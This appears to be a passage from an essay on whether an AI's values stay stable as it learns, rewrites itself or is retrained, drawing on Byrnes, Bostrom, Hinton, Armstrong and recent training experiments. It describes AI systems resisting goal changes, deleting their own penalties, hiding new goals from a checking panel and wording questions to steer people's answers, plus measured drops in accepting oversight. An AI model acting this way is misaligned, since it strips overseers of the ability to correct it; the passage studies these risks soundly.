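An agent could also lose its scruples by simplifying its values. The essay *Value systematization*, which is about deep learning in general, describes how an agent might come to represent its existing values as special cases of simpler, broader ones. For example, a machine that values honesty, keeping promises and comforting the sick might notice that all three usually make people happier. If it then comes to value them only for that reason, it will lie whenever that would make people happier. The essay describes this process as the most plausible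 way for advanced AIs to acquire goals that give them a reason to take over. But a preference for simplicity doesn't determine which simple value the agent adopts. The same machine could decide that its three values are all ways of respecting people's wishes, which would give it a reason not to drug people to make them happier.

### Labels that go out of date

The dilemma over whether to keep updating the label for pain gets worse as a machine outgrows its teachers. A frozen label stops fitting sooner when the machine forms new concepts faster, and inventing more technology gives the machine more chances to exploit a label that keeps changing.

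Byrnes leans towards updating because people's reactions also keep changing with experience. He also hopes to postpone the problem by having his machine at first only think and talk about future technology, so it could work on the dangers before anyone built the technology. But he admits that thinking alone can change what concepts mean. He quotes Wei Dai, a writer on AI and philosophy, who argues that losing faith in God is a fairly mild change, because the world still contains oneself, other people and matter. A description of the world in terms of microscopic particles doesn't contain people at all. A machine that came to think this way would have to work out again what its concern for people applied to.

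Byrnes used to associate freezing the labels with a less ruthless machine, but now thinks this was a mistake. Freezing by itself produces things like phobias, in which an old reaction persists after the reason for it is gone. A machine with frozen labels might keep avoiding whatever once looked like pain without becoming any kinder.

This dilemma applies most directly to the systems Byrnes assumes, which keep learning from reward while they work. Developers of an ordinary language model face it only when they retrain the model.

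### Fixed values and open ones

Byrnes describes a related dilemma about whether designers should fix a machine's values permanently. If they fix a value, such as the belief that torture is wrong, the machine can't improve on it, and the value may break down when the world changes radically. If they let it change, nobody can predict what the machine will want after years of new ideas.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues against locking today's values into a powerful machine. People in medieval Europe watched torture as entertainment, and slavery was legal in the American South until the 1860s. Locking in the values of those times would have made moral progress much harder, and people today are presumably wrong about some things too.

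The computer scientist Ernest Davis takes nearly the opposite view in a review quoted in *Superintelligence 20*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book. He suggests choosing admirable people who are dead, so that the AI can't manipulate them, and telling the AI to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. He would feel safer with a superintelligence guided by the morality of 2014, or even of 1700, than with one that worked out morality for itself. A member of the reading group replied that the AI could rewrite the books that describe these people.

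Many of the most admired people of 1700 accepted slavery, so a machine that avoided only what they disapproved of might accept it too. Davis could answer that he wants only a minimum standard, which would at least stop the machine from exterminating anybody. His rule protects people from the worst outcomes but gives up some of the improvement Bostrom hopes for.

Byrnes leans towards leaving values open and relying on the machine's foresight to preserve what matters to it. He points out that humanity would face the same dilemma if AI were impossible, since nobody can predict what people will value in a thousand years. But a fast enough machine could go through a century of reflection in a few weeks, so people would have very little time to notice its values changing, whether or not its design resembled a brain.

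### Whether a caring machine would keep its care

A capable machine might also change its values deliberately, by rewriting its own code. Hinton thinks a machine with maternal instincts wouldn't remove them. According to ABC Color, he said a mother may wish she could sleep while her baby cries, but wouldn't want to lose the instinct that gets her up, because she knows the baby would suffer without it. Zhao (2025) describes him arguing a year earlier that most mothers would keep the instinct even though life might be easier without it.

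Whether this works depends on how the machine judges a change to itself. Suppose Learner C, which loses 1.5 when the toy's owner is distressed, could delete that penalty. It would then take the toy and receive the full reward of 1. If C judges the deletion by the reward it would receive afterward, deleting the penalty is worth 1 and keeping it is worth 0, so C deletes it. If C judges by its current rewards, which still count the owner's distress, the deletion is worth 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so C keeps the penalty.

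The mother in Hinton's example judges by what she cares about now. People with ordinary sympathy don't always do this, because they sometimes look away from suffering to feel better. So Hinton's claim is plausible for a machine that cares what happens to people, but not for one that just finds their distress unpleasant and wants the feeling to stop. Byrnes thinks the drives he proposes, if they worked at all, would also lead a machine to preserve them, but he says he hasn't thought about this very carefully.

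Hinton claimed only that "most of them" would keep the instinct (Fortune, 2025). Even a machine that wanted to keep it could damage it by accident while rewriting itself or designing a successor. If each machine had a 99% chance of passing the instinct on intact, its chance of surviving a hundred generations would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

Bostrom considers a way to catch such accidents in a system of many agents. Each upgrade would go to a few agents first, and a panel of agents without it would check that the upgraded ones still had good motives before the rest received it. But the panel could test its methods only on agents no more capable than existing ones, and an upgraded agent might hide its new goals.

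TechCentral.ie reports a more basic objection to Hinton from the philosopher Paul Thagard, who argues that human maternal instincts depend on chemistry and physiology that computers lack, so a machine could at best simulate caring. The article adds that a simulation doesn't guarantee how the machine will behave once its incentives change. The worry about incentives is reasonable, but it doesn't follow from the lack of hormones. A machine without them could have a lasting motive to protect people, and mothers who have them sometimes neglect their children.

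### When a pupil starts to resist its lessons

A machine that protects a good drive from change may also protect a bad one. According to Bostrom, this makes timing a problem, because a young AI may be too simple to represent anything like human values, while a superintelligent one that could represent them might resist any attempt to change its goals. His book doesn't say how capable an AI would have to be before it resisted. Presumably the machine would have to understand that a lesson would change what it wanted, and have some way of avoiding the lesson.

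Designers can't easily avoid this by switching the machine on only when it is ready to learn human values. *Superintelligence 20* explains that a machine may need to act in the world for a while before it has the necessary concepts, and it needs some goals to act.

Bostrom considers giving the AI simple temporary goals and replacing them once it understands human values well enough. But the AI would pursue the temporary goals for their own sake, so it might resist replacing them. It would be less likely to resist if one of those goals was to accept its programmers' guidance.

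Bostrom also considers copying how people acquire values, which he calls value accretion. The AI would start with a few dispositions and add goals in response to experience. Raising an AI like a child would be a version of this. He warns that a machine with a poor copy of the human dispositions might acquire quite different goals from the same experiences. A machine might also have a reason to switch the process off, since each new goal would compete with the goals it already had.

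People rarely try to stop their own values from changing. Bostrom attributes this partly to the fact that people don't consistently maximize one fixed goal. A member of the reading group asked why an AI should be any more consistent. Others suggested further reasons for the human case, including that people can't reliably edit their own minds and that they underestimate how much their values will change. Those two limits wouldn't apply to a machine that could edit itself and predict the results accurately, so the human case gives little reassurance about such a machine.

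A machine could resist its lessons without openly refusing them. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) describes an agent that learns its values by asking people questions, so its choice of questions can influence its future values. Suppose a machine wants to generate electricity and is deciding whether to ask people if it should protect a valley. If they say yes, it will come to value the valley and generate 4 units. If they say no, or if it doesn't ask, it will generate 10. If it expects a yes with probability 0.6, then by its present values asking is worth 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 10 = 6.4, and not asking is worth 10. It therefore doesn't ask, or it words the question so that people are likely to say no.

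Armstrong points out that designers can't avoid this by starting with a machine that has no motives, since it would have no reason to learn. An assistance game does avoid it, because learning what people want shows the machine how to serve them without changing its aim of serving them. But even that machine may stop deferring to people once it is confident that it knows what they want.

Bostrom's problem may be less severe for language models. They learn detailed concepts of what people value during pretraining, before developers teach them to act as assistants. This gives developers some time when a model can understand human values but can do little to resist further training. That time may be short if the later training also makes the model much more capable.

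### What further training does to character

Researchers have begun to test how well a model's trained dispositions survive further training. The results are only indirect evidence about a machine that could resist change or rewrite itself, because none of the models tested had outgrown its teachers and the developers chose the later training.

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reviews experiments on character training, which teaches a model a chosen set of traits, and describes the results as unclear. In one experiment, the effects of training a model on documents describing its principles lasted through later reinforcement learning for harmlessness. That isn't very surprising, because the later training would have rewarded much the same behavior. More impressively, the effects of training against scheming weakened only slightly when developers later trained the model's abilities. But in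 other experiments, training for ability removed some of the effects of earlier alignment training, and so did a small proportion of conflicting examples.

*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) describes a model that researchers rewarded for beneficial traits and then trained to give bad health advice. Its health advice got worse, but its scores on three broader tests of alignment fell by only 0.07, 0.08 and 0.16, and it resisted the harmful training better than the version from before the reward training. The researchers call this evidence preliminary. They didn't compare the model with one that had received the same amount of ordinary reward training, so they can't tell whether the beneficial traits made the difference.

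Compassion has been less durable in some tests. In *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026), compassion that researchers had added before post-training weakened during it, by an amount that depended on the subject matter. The paper cites earlier work in which further training on code damaged a model's safety training less than general chat or examples of helpfulness did, apparently because code has little in common with the material used to teach safety. If the same holds for compassion, later lessons about how to treat people could damage it more than programming lessons would. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), however, reports evidence that models learn robust values especially well from documents about compassion for animals, though the high cost of full training prevented a clean comparison with instruction tuning.

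An overall score can also hide damage to the dispositions that matter most. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a preliminary run in which researchers gave a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, harmful training and then asked it 282 test questions. Its overall rate of aligned answers fell by 2.6 points, which was within the margin of error. But its score for declining power and resources it didn't need fell by about 18 points, and its score for accepting oversight fell by about 16, although the oversight result was borderline.
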